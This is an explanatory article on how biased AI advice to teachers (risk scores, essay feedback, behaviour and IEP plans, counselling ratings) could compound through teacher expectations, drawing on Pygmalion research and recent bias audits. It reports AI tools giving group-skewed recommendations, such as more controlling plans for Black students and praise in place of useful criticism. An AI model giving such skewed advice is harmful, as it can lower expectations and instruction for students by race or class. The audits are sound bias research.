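# How biased AI recommendations could compound through teachers' expectations of students

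## Teacher expectations, AI advice and the proposed loop

A teacher expectation is what a teacher believes a student will achieve, or can achieve, in a given period. Teachers form these beliefs mainly from a student's earlier grades and achievement, and psychologists have argued since the 1960s over how much the beliefs themselves affect what students learn. Artificial intelligence (AI) has since become another source of these expectations. AI systems score students' risk of failing, recommend courses, comment on essays and draft support plans. Tests of some systems have found that their output differs by race, class or gender when the students' records are the same. If those differences shape teachers' expectations, and if expectations affect learning, some students could get lower results. Those results could then be fed back into the systems as data and seem to justify more of the same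 advice.

### Why an expectation may come true

A teacher's expectation can come true without having caused the outcome. Suppose a maths teacher expects in September that Maya will do badly, and she gets a low grade in June. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) separates three possible explanations: accuracy, perceptual bias and self-fulfilling prophecy.

The teacher may have been right. Perhaps Maya never mastered fractions the year before, the teacher saw this in her record, and Maya would have struggled in any classroom. This is accuracy, meaning that the teacher's belief matches the student but did not cause her to struggle.

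Suppose instead that Maya learns as much as her classmates, but the teacher reads her half-finished solutions as confusion and gives another student the benefit of the doubt for identical work. This is perceptual bias, in which a teacher's expectation affects how he judges or grades a student's work but not what the student has learned. If a stranger marked her final exam, she would do as well as her classmates.

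Alternatively, Maya might start the year able to pass. Her teacher expects little of her, so sets her easier problems and encourages her less, and by June she really does know less. She now scores low on the stranger's exam too. The teacher's expectation was a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it was false in September but became true by June as a result of how the teacher treated her.

Most expectations are partly accurate and partly wrong. Jussim estimates that accuracy accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the reason expectations predict achievement. The remainder matters for the loop. An expectation is inaccurate to the extent that the student's measured achievement, ability and motivation do not explain it. An expectancy effect is a change in the student's actual achievement caused by that inaccuracy. Researchers often use the term for perceptual bias in the teacher's judgment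 as well, but the difference matters when software uses grades, because a biased grade enters the record even when the student has learned as much as everyone else.

### The Pygmalion experiment

The best-known test of the idea took place at an elementary school in South San Francisco, which was given the pseudonym Oak School. Robert Rosenthal, a Harvard psychologist, and Lenore Jacobson, a school principal in the district, gave the pupils an intelligence test that their teachers were unlikely to know, Flanagan's Tests of General Ability. They renamed it the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition" and told the teachers that it could identify children about to make an unusual intellectual spurt. In *Unfinished Pygmalion*, Snow (1969) dates this first testing to May 1964. That autumn, each of the 18 teachers received a list of one to nine "bloomers" in the class. The names, about 20% of the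 school, came from a table of random numbers. Rosenthal and Jacobson (1966) explain in *Teachers' Expectancies* that the treatment consisted only of naming these children to their teachers.

Eight months later, the pupils retook the test. The bloomers had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the other children 8.4, a difference that chance would produce about two times in a hundred. The size of the difference varied by grade.

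| Grade | Gain, other children (number) | Gain, bloomers (number) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 (48) | 27.4 (7) | +15.4 |
| 2 | 7.0 (47) | 16.5 (12) | +9.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 (40) | 5.0 (14) | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 (49) | 5.6 (12) | +3.4 |
| 5 | 17.5 (26) | 17.4 (9) | −0.1 |
| 6 | 10.7 (45) | 10.0 (11) | −0.7 |
| All | 8.4 (255) | 12.2 (65) | +3.8 |

Nearly all of the effect comes from 19 children in the first two grades. Rosenthal and Jacobson called the effects there dramatic in *Pygmalion in the Classroom*, the 1968 book that made the experiment famous. Almost half of these bloomers gained at least 20 points, compared with a fifth of their classmates. The investigators also considered whether teachers might have coached their bloomers during the retest. A school administrator who did not know which children were on the lists retested three classes, and the effect was, if anything, larger.

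Snow, who reanalysed the data with the Stanford researcher Janet Elashoff, criticised the measurements. The test had no norms for IQs below 60, and the first-graders began with an average reasoning IQ of 58. One child's reasoning IQ went from 17 to 148, then to 110 and 112. Another child had successive verbal IQs of 183, 166, 221 and 168 on a test without norms above 160. About a fifth of the pupils first tested had dropped out of the data. Jussim lists five bloomers with gains such as 17 to 110 and 111 to 208, and says the difference between bloomers and controls disappears without those five.

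Random selection offers a partial defence, since a faulty test should, on average over many children, err as often for one group as for the other. But there were only seven bloomers in first grade and twelve in second, so a few wildly inaccurate scores in one group could produce the published result.

Rosenthal and a colleague repeated the experiment in two middle-class schools in a small Midwestern town and found no advantage for bloomers in total or verbal IQ. In reasoning IQ, girls had benefited at Oak School, but this time boys did, and girls named as bloomers gained about ten points less than other girls. Rosenthal and Jacobson reported this in a footnote and offered no explanation. Later attempts by others also had mixed results, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) cites a review in which only slightly over a third of replications succeeded. In a later book chapter,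 *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, Jussim points out that the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Critics put the effect on IQ at zero, and advocates say it is very small. IQ is also hard to change, and finding no effect on it leaves open whether expectations affect ordinary school achievement.

The false test is the part of the experiment most relevant to AI advice, because it gave teachers baseless predictions about individual children from an outside source with scientific authority. Herbert Kohl, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in 1968, reprinted the notice that introduced the study to the teachers, which invoked both Harvard and the National Science Foundation. He supposed that this authority had persuaded them to trust a paper test over their own knowledge of their pupils. That explanation fits poorly with Snow's review, which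 reports that the teachers could not remember the names on the lists and said they had hardly glanced at them.

Skewed AI advice would resemble the bloomer lists in its source and authority, but much of it would be correct, which gives teachers a reason to trust the rest. Its errors would differ by student group, whereas those in Rosenthal and Jacobson's lists were random. It could also lower expectations, which the Oak School lists were not designed to do. Teachers may see AI advice every week in a dashboard or a draft, while the Oak School teachers got one list in the autumn.

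### How researchers state the size of an effect

Expectancy research relies on measures such as the standard deviation (SD), which describes how far scores typically fall from their average. IQ tests usually have an SD of 15, so about two-thirds of people score within 15 points of the average.

The measure *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the SD. Gains at Oak School had an SD of 13.5 points among the other children and 15.0 among the bloomers, or about 13.8 for the two groups together. The difference of 3.8 points therefore gives a *d* of 3.8 ÷ 13.8, or about 0.28. Dividing by the conventional SD of 15 gives 0.25, so it matters which SD an author has used.

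A correlation (*r*) measures how closely two things move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If each child on a list counts as 1 and every other child as 0, the same result is an *r* of about 0.11. Squaring that gives roughly 0.01, so the lists account for about 1% of the variation in the children's gains.

Studies of expectations that teachers form themselves usually report a standardised coefficient, which is the number of standard deviations (SDs) by which the outcome changes when one predictor rises by one SD and the others stay fixed. Jussim gives 0.1 to 0.2 as typical. If two pupils have the same earlier scores, background and motivation, but their teacher rates one of them one SD higher, a model with a coefficient of 0.15 predicts that the higher-rated pupil will finish the year 0.15 SD ahead. That is a little over two points on a test with an SD of 15.

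A *d* from an experiment and a coefficient of this kind are not interchangeable. The *d* compares children on the list with children off it, regardless of how much the list changed the teacher's expectations. The coefficient measures how much the outcome differs per SD of teacher expectation.

### What AI tools now give teachers

Some AI advice directly expresses an expectation about a student. A risk score is a prediction that a student will fail or drop out. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026), which deals mainly with universities, warns that such a label can change how staff treat a student and reduce the support they offer, and so bring about the predicted outcome. Placement advice, which recommends a course or programme, similarly expresses an expectation. The same paper compares biased recommendations of this kind to tracking, the old practice of sorting students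 into higher and lower streams.

Other tools imply an expectation without stating one. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) examines the personalised feedback that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give on student writing. A comment that praises effort and asks for little revision suggests a different view of the student than one that criticises the argument in detail.

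Support plans do this at greater length. In the United States, an individualized education program (IEP) sets out the teaching and services that a student with a disability will receive, and a 504 plan sets out accommodations. An IEP draft can also serve as a behaviour plan. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) includes a set of sixth-grade IEPs from a GPT model. All of them contained a system for reinforcing positive behaviour, and many also included short-term behavioural goals or instructions for the teacher to use timers to keep the student on task.

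AI use among teachers rose steeply in 2025 and has since levelled off. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) cites EdWeek Research Center surveys in which 34% of US teachers used AI in their work in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. A follow-up in November 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026), put use at about the same level as a year before. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) gives a similar Gallup figure of 59% of K-12 educators for the previous year.

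These totals are only a rough guide to exposure, because they count teachers who use AI only to make worksheets and may miss those who see a risk score in the district's software but do not think of it as AI. Figures for particular tasks are more useful, though slightly older. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a survey report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that 57% of licensed special-education teachers used AI to help with IEPs or 504 plans in the 2024–25 school year, up from 39% the year before, when the question was worded slightly differently. Fifteen per cent used it to write a plan in full. Teachers do not always choose to be exposed to AI. In the same survey, 24% of teachers said that AI had appeared automatically in a tool they already used.

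Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* draws on late-2025 surveys of teachers in England by the polling company Teacher Tapp. Among teachers who had used AI for schoolwork, 46% used it for marking and 39% for school reports, and some used it to draft targets for special-needs plans. Marking and reports matter here because they go into the record that the next teacher or system will read.

Few schools have set rules for how teachers use AI. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman) reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers from February and March 2026. In the survey, 18% had received any formal guidance on using AI, and 58% had received no guidance of any kind on using it for grading and feedback.

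### The argument in five premises

The proposed loop is a chain of five claims, each with a quantity that research could in principle measure.

1. The advice is skewed. An AI system gives systematically different advice about groups of students whose records are otherwise the same. The size of the difference, in SDs, is the skew (*b*). Researchers look for it with a paired audit: they give the tool student descriptions that differ only in a group marker, such as a name, and compare the advice.
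2. Teachers absorb it. Uptake (*w*) is the share of a difference in advice that ends up in the teacher's own expectation. It is 0 for a teacher who ignores the tool and 1 for a teacher who adopts its view entirely.
3. Expectations change learning. The effect per unit of expectation (*e*) is the number of SDs of achievement that a student gains or loses over a school year for each SD of inaccurate expectation.
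4. The change lasts. Persistence (*p*) is the share of one year's effect on achievement that is still there a year later.
5. Results return as data. A return path is any route by which this year's results or records shape next year's AI advice. Carry-over (*c*) is the share of last year's skew that re-enters the advice through grades, notes and placements. Amplification (*a*) is the extra skew that the system adds for each SD of real gap it has helped to create.

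Skew, uptake and an effect on learning are together enough to open a gap in learning within a single year. If any of them is zero, the advice opens no such gap. The gap compounds when it grows beyond its first-year size, either towards a plateau or without limit, and this also depends on persistence and the return path. Carry-over can happen even if no one has learned less. If Maya's teacher marks her down because of perceptual bias, her grade can lower next year's risk score even though her knowledge is intact.

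No published study appears to have followed the whole chain from biased advice to teachers' expectations, measured learning and the following year's advice. The evidence comes from studies of individual links, often by researchers who were not thinking about AI. *Equity and Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2021) comes closest to stating the complete idea, warning that human and machine biases may compound through feedback. Its main precedent is a simulation of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur. In the simulation, officers found more crime where the program had sent them, and the new records made its predictions more biased.

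The same paper describes how the loop could also reduce unequal treatment. It compares two hypothetical versions of a classroom tool that make identical predictions but present them differently. One makes teachers feel confirmed in what they already believe about a student, including when they are wrong, which risks maintaining or amplifying unequal treatment. The other leads teachers to question those beliefs, which could reduce it.

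## How AI advice about students differs by group

The first premise is that AI systems give systematically different advice about students whose records are the same. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, researchers at two Polish universities, tested this in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote 900 vignettes, or short descriptions of students, and asked six large language models to answer as a school counsellor with 15 years' experience. They changed only the label for the student, for example from "low-income" to "affluent", so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the label.

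### Ratings from a simulated school counsellor

The vignettes covered ten decisions, including course placement, discipline, selection for gifted programmes and graduation planning. Each decision had nine levels of information. The barest vignettes contained only the label, others added vague praise or criticism, and the fullest gave figures such as a grade point average of 2.8 and attendance of 88%. There were ten versions of each combination, for a total of 900 vignettes. Each vignette was run under 15 conditions: eight combinations of race and gender, four social classes, two kinds of immigrant or first-generation background, and a control that mentioned only "a student". Six models answered three multiple-choice questions per vignette under each condition, producing 243,000 answers, each scored from 1 to 4.

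The researchers compared each group's average score with the control's. For six of the ten decisions, the answers to the three questions agreed well enough to combine, which gave 756 comparisons across decisions, information levels and groups. In 111 of these (14.7%), the group differed significantly from the control after a correction for the number of tests. Chance should account for only five or six of the 111.

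Social class had the most consistent effect. In graduation planning, when given only the label, the models rated low-income students 0.59 points below the control and affluent students 0.39 points above it. The 0.98-point gap is almost a third of the range from the lowest answer to the highest. The table gives some of the larger differences.

| Decision | Information given | Group | Points from control |
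|---|---|---|---|
| Graduation planning | Label only | Low-income | −0.59 |
| Graduation planning | Label only | Affluent | +0.39 |
| College counselling | Label only | Low-income | −0.42 |
| College counselling | Label only | Affluent | +0.47 |
| College counselling | Label only | African American female | +0.37 |
| College counselling | Label only | Asian female | +0.36 |
| Gifted selection | Label only | Immigrant | −0.34 |
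| Gifted selection | Vague criticism | African American male | +0.56 |
| Gifted selection | Vague criticism | Asian female | +0.52 |

The effect of race varied by group and setting. Asian students did well in most settings, and African American girls scored above the control in college counselling. Hispanic boys scored below the control, by 0.36 points for extracurricular activities and 0.28 points for gifted selection.

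The last two rows of the table show why a difference from the control can mislead. When a vignette described a student in vaguely negative terms, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", nearly every labelled group scored higher than the unlabelled student. African American boys and Asian girls both gained more than half a point in gifted selection, but their scores differed by only 0.04 points. A gap in learning depends on the difference between groups, so an increase shared by labelled groups matters much less than the 0.98-point difference between low-income and affluent students.

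Ignoring direction, the average difference from the control was 0.19 points when the vignette described the student vaguely and 0.07 when it gave concrete figures, which is one reason to consider richer student records as a remedy. When average grades and attendance accompanied the label, the difference fell from 0.31 points to 0.08 for social class and from 0.15 to 0.06 for race. Figures could also reverse a difference. When asked whether a student's problems came from lack of effort or from outside factors, the models attributed immigrant students' problems to lack of effort more than the control's after vague praise (by 0.25 points), but less than the control's when the vignette gave average figures (by 0.30).

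The differences also varied by model. Averaged over decisions and information levels, the ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 differed significantly from the control for only one of the 14 groups, working-class students. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest differences by class. When the vignettes contained average grades and attendance, DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 points above the control on average, while the other models' average differences were close to zero.

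### Converting points into standard deviations

Comparing these figures with effects on achievement requires converting points into SDs, but Adamczyk and colleagues report no SDs. The scale limits what the SD could be. If advice about a school's students were spread evenly across the four answers, the SD would be 1.12 points. If 40% of it fell on each of the two middle answers and 10% on each end, the SD would be 0.81 points.

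The paper's significance levels allow a rough check of the standard deviation. Each combination of decision, information level and group has 180 answers (ten versions, three questions and six models). In college counselling, a difference of 0.37 points was significant at the 0.001 level, but a difference of 0.36 only at the 0.01 level. In an ordinary *t*-test on 180 separate answers per group, that boundary implies a standard deviation of about one point. It would be lower if the reported levels already include the correction for multiple tests, or if the researchers averaged the three questions first. A standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.1 points is therefore a reasonable assumption.

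| Difference | Points | SDs, if one SD is 1.1 to 0.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income to affluent, graduation planning, label only | 0.98 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Average from control, class labels, label only | 0.31 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| Average from control, all groups, vague descriptions | 0.19 | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Average from control, class labels, average figures | 0.08 | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Average from control, all groups, concrete figures | 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.09 |

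Only the first row compares two groups with each other. The other rows show distances from the control without their direction, so they don't show how far apart two groups are. If the advice for low-income and affluent students with average records differed from the control by 0.08 points in opposite directions, the skew between the two groups would be 0.16 points, or 0.15 to 0.20 SD. If both differed in the same direction, the skew could be close to zero. The averages are also slightly too high, because chance differences can't cancel out when their direction is ignored.

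This experiment suggests a skew of zero to 0.2 SD for a tool that has a student's grades and attendance. The figure of about one SD applies when a teacher enters only the student's social class.

### Feedback on writing

Skew is easy to measure in ratings on a scale, but most teachers get prose from AI tools, and differences in prose are harder to interpret. For *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky at Stanford asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama) to comment as a middle-school English teacher would on each of 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a supposed face on Mars. They then repeated the request with one added sentence about the writer, for example that the student was Black, had a learning disability or was unmotivated. For most of these labels, they also tested a contrasting one,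 such as White or motivated.

Researchers compared AI feedback on the same essays under different student labels and identified the 20 words that most reliably distinguished the feedback for each label. Feedback for Black students used "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often, and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often. Feedback for Hispanic students focused on English, vocabulary and family. Similarly, feedback for English learners focused on spelling and verb tense and gave less attention to reasoning and counterarguments. Feedback for girls used "love" and "wonderful" more often. Students with a learning disability got encouragement and advice to make their writing shorter and easier to follow. White students got more criticism of their arguments and more requests for evidence.

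The researchers also measured what share of the feedback, excluding common words and words about the essay topic, consisted of the 20 words typical of each label. Labelling the student as Black raised the share of that label's words from 1.0% in unlabelled feedback to 2.9%. The corresponding share rose from 4.9% to 8.7% for English learners and from 3.3% to 6.6% for students with a learning disability, but only from 6.1% to 6.7% for girls. Some increase was to be expected, because the researchers drew the word lists from the same feedback they measured. The results are better evidence of what changed in the feedback than of how much better or worse the advice became.

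Praise can disadvantage a student when it takes the place of useful criticism. Suppose two students hand in the same essay, with a central claim that has no evidence behind it. One is told that the claim is unsupported and asked to find two facts from the article. The other is told that her personal story is powerful. The first comment implies that the student can fix the argument. The second gives the student no chance to practise fixing it, and a teacher who skims the comment before passing it on has no reason to think that this student could do more. *Marked Pedagogies* connects this to research on human teachers, who have given more praise and less criticism when they believed that a student belonged to a minority, in part for fear of appearing racist.

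A warm comment does not always convey a low expectation, and a friendly tone may be right for a student who has stopped trying. Cold comments can also convey low expectations. Students labelled as low achievers got curt corrections of spelling, while those labelled as high achievers got suggestions for developing their ideas. Both the warm and the curt comments dealt less with the student's argument. The study covered the wording of the comments, not what teachers concluded about the students, so it provides no estimate of the skew in SDs.

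Few teachers will type a student's race into a prompt, so weaker cues matter. When Tan and her colleagues replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same language appeared, but the effects were smaller and less consistent. Gendered words inside an essay can also change the feedback, and they would remain if names were removed from the prompt. For *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) swapped such words in 600 student essays, for instance "he" for "she", and measured how much the meaning of the feedback changed. In all six models, changing male words to female ones had a larger effect than the reverse. Stating the writer's gender in the prompt affected only the GPT and Llama models. Comments were more controlling when the cues were female and more often left choices to the student when they were male.

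### Behaviour plans and special-education plans

Two tests examined products sold or offered to schools, which add their own instructions and safeguards to a language model. The non-profit Common Sense Media ran the first in 2025. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), its researchers asked MagicSchool and Google's Gemini for a behaviour plan for a student who struggled with reading and was aggressive. They made the same request 50 times with names common among white Americans and 50 times with names common among Black Americans, half of them male and half female.

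Across the whole set, the plans for students with Black-coded names were more punitive. Gemini's plan for Annie called for consistent, calm responses to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. The plan for Lakeesha called for "immediate" responses, with reinforcement for "desired behaviors". The plan for Kareem advised the teacher to define expectations and teach replacement behaviours, but included no reinforcement. Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, told Chalkbeat that the pattern was apparent only across a large sample. A teacher who asks for a single plan would therefore not see it.

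Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the result. Google still switched off the Google Classroom shortcut that generated behaviour strategies while it ran more tests. MagicSchool pointed out that its product warns about bias and tells users not to enter students' names. The companies' failure to reproduce the result is a reason for caution, since the examples show the direction of a difference but not its size. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* goes beyond race and recommends that teachers avoid using AI to generate behaviour plans, IEPs, 504 plans or progress reports, because the tools work from limited information and these documents draw on many sources over a long time.

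The second test has exact counts. In July 2024, Michael Hardy of Stanford used the IEP assistant in Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tool, and published the results in an appendix to *Autoscoring Anticlimax*. He described a struggling student in a third-grade maths class who was good at sports, and changed only the student's race between requests. Adding spaces to the request made the tool write a different plan. After he removed duplicates, 69 plans remained.

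| Recommendation in the plan | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23) | White (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring by someone other than the teacher | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Student mentorship | 8% | 0% | 24% |
| Timers to keep the student on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Short-term behavioural goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |
| Consistent use of routines | 60% | 30% | 5% |
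| Class leadership opportunities | 40% | 57% | 24% |
| Reinforcement of positive behaviour | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The White student's plans offered more teaching, while the Black student's plans offered more control of behaviour. This contributes more directly to the feedback loop than a difference in tone, because a teacher who followed the plans would give the White student more instruction. A few recommendations, such as class leadership, favoured the Black student.

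Hardy deliberately gave Khanmigo poor input. He entered the student's race instead of a diagnosis in the form's disability field and provided no test scores. The plans also came from near-copies of one request with different spacing, so they carry less information than 69 independent cases would, and the published significance tests may overstate the certainty of the differences. The experiment shows that Khanmigo's safeguards at the time did not prevent large differences when the input was bad, but it is weak evidence about plans based on a full evaluation of a child.

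### Grades and tutoring

The evidence on AI-generated grades is inconsistent. Hardy asked ChatGPT to score one third-grader's story on writing conventions. It gave the story 1 out of 2 when the prompt described the student as White and 0 when it described the student as Black. He ran each version once, so variation between runs could explain the difference. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing differently depending on race, social class and type of school. In *Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, a 2026 conference poster on writing by 652 adolescents, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 gave several groups higher scores when given demographic information.

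An inflated grade does not protect a student from the loop, because it can hide a need for help just as unearned praise can. A model may also respond to a student's group even when nothing labels it, because the way a student writes can act as a proxy for background, as *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Research on AI tutors, which teach students rather than advise teachers, suggests that the results depend on the task. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested five tutors on maths, physics and chemistry problems with a simulated student, and varied the information they had about the student's background. First language and immigration affected tutoring quality more than gender or social class did, whereas class had the largest effect in the counselling vignettes. The smallest tutor was the most consistent across groups. Extra training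 in teaching methods shifted one tutor's bias from some aspects of tutoring to others but did not remove it.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) scored eight models from 0 to 1 on how fairly they chose educational content for different students. One small Llama model had the best score (0.87) and another had the worst (0.20), while GPT-4.1 (0.41) scored lower than the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini (0.67). The task came from *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues), which had found significant differences by group in nine earlier models. A school therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will be fairer, or that a model that is fair in one task will be fair in another.

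### Risk scores and unequal error rates

Many early-warning systems don't use a language model. They estimate a student's risk of failing from data such as grades, attendance and logins. If such a system has no information about race or class, two students with the same record get the same score, so a paired audit will find no skew. The system can still make a particular kind of mistake more often for one group than for another.

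A hypothetical system flags students as likely to fail. In each of two groups of 1,000 students, six out of ten flags are correct, and the system flags six out of ten of the students who will fail. The groups differ only in how many students fail.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who will fail | 200 | 400 |
| Students flagged | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged, and will fail | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged, but would pass (false alarms) | 80 | 160 |
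| Not flagged, but will fail (misses) | 80 | 160 |
| False alarms as a share of those who would pass | 10% | 27% |

Flags are equally reliable in both groups, but a student in group B who is on course to pass is almost three times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. This happens because the groups fail at different rates. When they do, an imperfect system cannot equalise the reliability of the flags, the share of failures caught and the rate of false alarms all at once.

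Skewed advice and unequal error rates affect the loop differently. Skewed advice lowers expectations for a whole group relative to its records. In the example, false alarms and misses balance within each group, so the system underrates neither group on average. A gap opens only if a false alarm does more harm than a miss does good. That could happen if teachers give up on flagged students, and the reverse could happen if a flag brings extra help. This conclusion also depends on the recorded outcomes being fair. If a school fails some students for behaviour it overlooks in others, a system trained on its records can predict those records well and still underrate what the students can learn.

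The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* summarises work by Idowu and colleagues on real systems whose algorithms monitor students' progress using institutional data, assessment data and online activity such as clicks and logins. They found that institutional data contributed most to the bias, which mainly concerned disability, age and gender.

### From vignettes to classrooms

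A vignette test is an experiment in which only the student's group label changes, so the label must have caused any difference in advice larger than the normal variation between runs. The label's effect is harder to isolate in advice about real students, because students from different groups also have different records.

How often a tool would receive the label in practice is a separate question. The label might come through a name, a field in the school's database or a remark by the teacher, and each may work differently. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six ways of conveying a person's background to seven language models. It found that the results were highly correlated overall but varied enough to change conclusions about bias, and it warns against relying on a single cue, especially an explicit one that seldom occurs in real use. *Demographic Probing of Large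 Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (2026) challenges the method more fundamentally, arguing that a single cue may not represent the group it is meant to. The weak effects of names in Tan's study support this caution, as does the format of the counselling test, in which the models had to reply with a single letter and could not ask for more information.

Some of the 0.98-point gap may be an accurate forecast about an unequal society. In the least detailed vignettes, a model told only that a student is poor has to predict whether she will end up in a service job or a profession, and its only evidence is that poor students enter the professions less often. A careful human forecaster would take that into account too. This reading fits the way the differences shrank when the vignettes included grades and attendance, but it fits less well where the question concerned a student's potential.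 Even if a forecast is accurate for the group, a teacher who expects a student to match the group's average will be wrong whenever that student differs from it.

None of these tests measured the advice's effects in a classroom. Adamczyk and colleagues say they cannot determine whether the biases would cause actual harm.

### Comparison with teachers' own bias

Teachers had biased expectations before they had AI tools, so skewed advice does not necessarily add to the existing bias. Adamczyk and colleagues cite research in which teachers expected less of poor and minority students than of others with equivalent results, were less likely to recommend disadvantaged students for demanding courses, and expected more of Asian students in maths. The models' ratings followed the same pattern for low-income and Asian students. However, the models rated African American girls above the control in college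 counselling, whereas research has found that teachers underestimate Black students. As noted earlier, the extra praise in AI feedback also occurs in human feedback.

These comparisons cover only the direction of bias. To compare its size, researchers would have to give the same vignettes to teachers and to models, and neither the counselling study nor the feedback study included teachers. It is therefore unknown whether the AI bias estimated above for students with ordinary records, 0 to 0.2 SD, is larger or smaller than the bias of the teachers who would read the advice.

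An AI tool that favors the same group as a teacher can widen or narrow the gap in her expectations, depending on whether its bias is larger or smaller than hers. Let *h* be the gap between two groups in her expectations that comes from her own bias, and *b* the corresponding gap in the tool's advice. If she averages her view with the tool's, giving the tool a weight of *w*, the gap becomes (1 − *w*)*h* + *wb*, a change of *w*(*b* − *h*). For example, if her own bias is 0.2 SD and she weights the two views equally, a tool with a bias of 0.1 SD reduces the gap to 0.15 SD, and one with a bias of 0.3 SD increases it to 0.25 SD.

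This assumes that the advice replaces part of the teacher's own judgment. If she instead keeps her view and treats the advice as further evidence for it, the tool adds *wb* to the gap, so even a tool less biased than she is will widen it.

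## Whether teachers adopt outside predictions about students

Biased advice changes a teacher's expectations only to the extent that she believes it. The extent of her belief, called uptake (*w*), is hard to measure because researchers usually record what teachers do with a prediction and seldom ask what teachers think of the student afterwards. The oldest evidence comes from experiments modelled on the Pygmalion study.

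### False predictions and familiar pupils

*Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) combined 18 experiments on children in grades 1 to 7. In 17 of them, researchers picked children at random and gave teachers favourable information about them. In the other, one of two similar groups spent a year in a class taught at a moderately higher level. On average the favoured children finished 0.11 SD ahead in IQ, which is less than two points, with results from individual experiments ranging from −0.13 to 0.55 SD. Five experiments found a significant benefit and none found significant harm. Larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, and a combined test that gave them more weight found no significant effect.

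A teacher who does not believe a prediction forms no new expectation from it, so it cannot produce an expectancy effect in her pupils. Few of the experimenters measured what teachers believed, so Raudenbush substituted the number of weeks teachers had taught the children before receiving the prediction.

| Weeks of contact before the prediction | Experiments | Mean effect (*d*) | IQ points, if one SD is 15 |
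|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.32 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| More than 2 | 8 | −0.04 | −0.6 |

Weeks of contact explained more than half of the variation between experiments, and adjusting for sample size made little difference. Coaching by testers who knew which children were on the list does not seem to explain the pattern, because early predictions also had an effect (0.21) when testers did not know. But the experiment with the largest effect of the four in the table's first row tested both conditions, and found an effect of 0.85 when testers knew and 0.19 when they did not.

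Jose and Cody, whose experiment is among the 18, delivered their predictions after about 19 weeks and found no effect. When they surveyed the teachers at the end, 61% said the test information had not led them to expect the children to improve. Some said they knew the children, their backgrounds, and what they could do.

Raudenbush explains this with cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people tend to ignore, misread or forget information that conflicts with their settled beliefs. A teacher has such beliefs about each child after months with a class. If she receives a prediction before the first lesson, she has none yet, so she adopts the prediction and interprets the child's first weeks through it.

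There is also a simpler explanation. The predictions were false, and teachers who knew the children could tell. Raudenbush objects that good judgment cannot explain why early predictions worked, but a teacher who has not met a child has little else to go on. If she combines her own estimate with independent advice as accurately as possible, the advice should get a weight of

*w* = *V*ₜ / (*V*ₜ + *V*ₐ)

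where *V*ₜ is the average squared error of her own estimate and *V*ₐ is that of the advice. If both are equally accurate, *w* is 0.5. If her own squared error is a quarter of the advice's, *w* is 0.2. Her error shrinks as she gets to know the child, and so does the weight. This would normally produce a gradual decline, whereas the effect in the experiments had almost gone after two weeks. Either teachers learn a great deal in two weeks, or they reject a prediction outright once it clashes with what they have seen.

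An AI forecast based on grades and attendance will usually agree with what teachers have seen, whereas a random prediction often clashes with a child's work. Teachers therefore have less reason to object to a small bias in the forecast. Their familiarity with students probably protects those students less against a mostly accurate tool than it did against the invented lists.

### Stronger persuasion as a rival explanation

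Teachers' prior contact with pupils may not fully explain why the effects were larger when researchers reached teachers early. Those researchers also tended to work harder at convincing teachers. In Carter's experiment, where teachers had not yet met their pupils, Carter falsified achievement scores, past grades and earlier teachers' ratings as well as IQ scores. In Maxwell's, the principal met each teacher during the first week to stress the importance of the IQ results. The effects in these two experiments were 0.30 and 0.55. Without them, the average effect for the ten experiments with two weeks' contact or less falls from 0.23 to about 0.18, so strong persuasion accounts for part of the early effect but probably not all of it.

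When a prediction arrives late in the year, the teacher's expectation may also have less time to affect test scores. Some of the decline could therefore come from a smaller effect on learning rather than from teachers being less likely to adopt the prediction.

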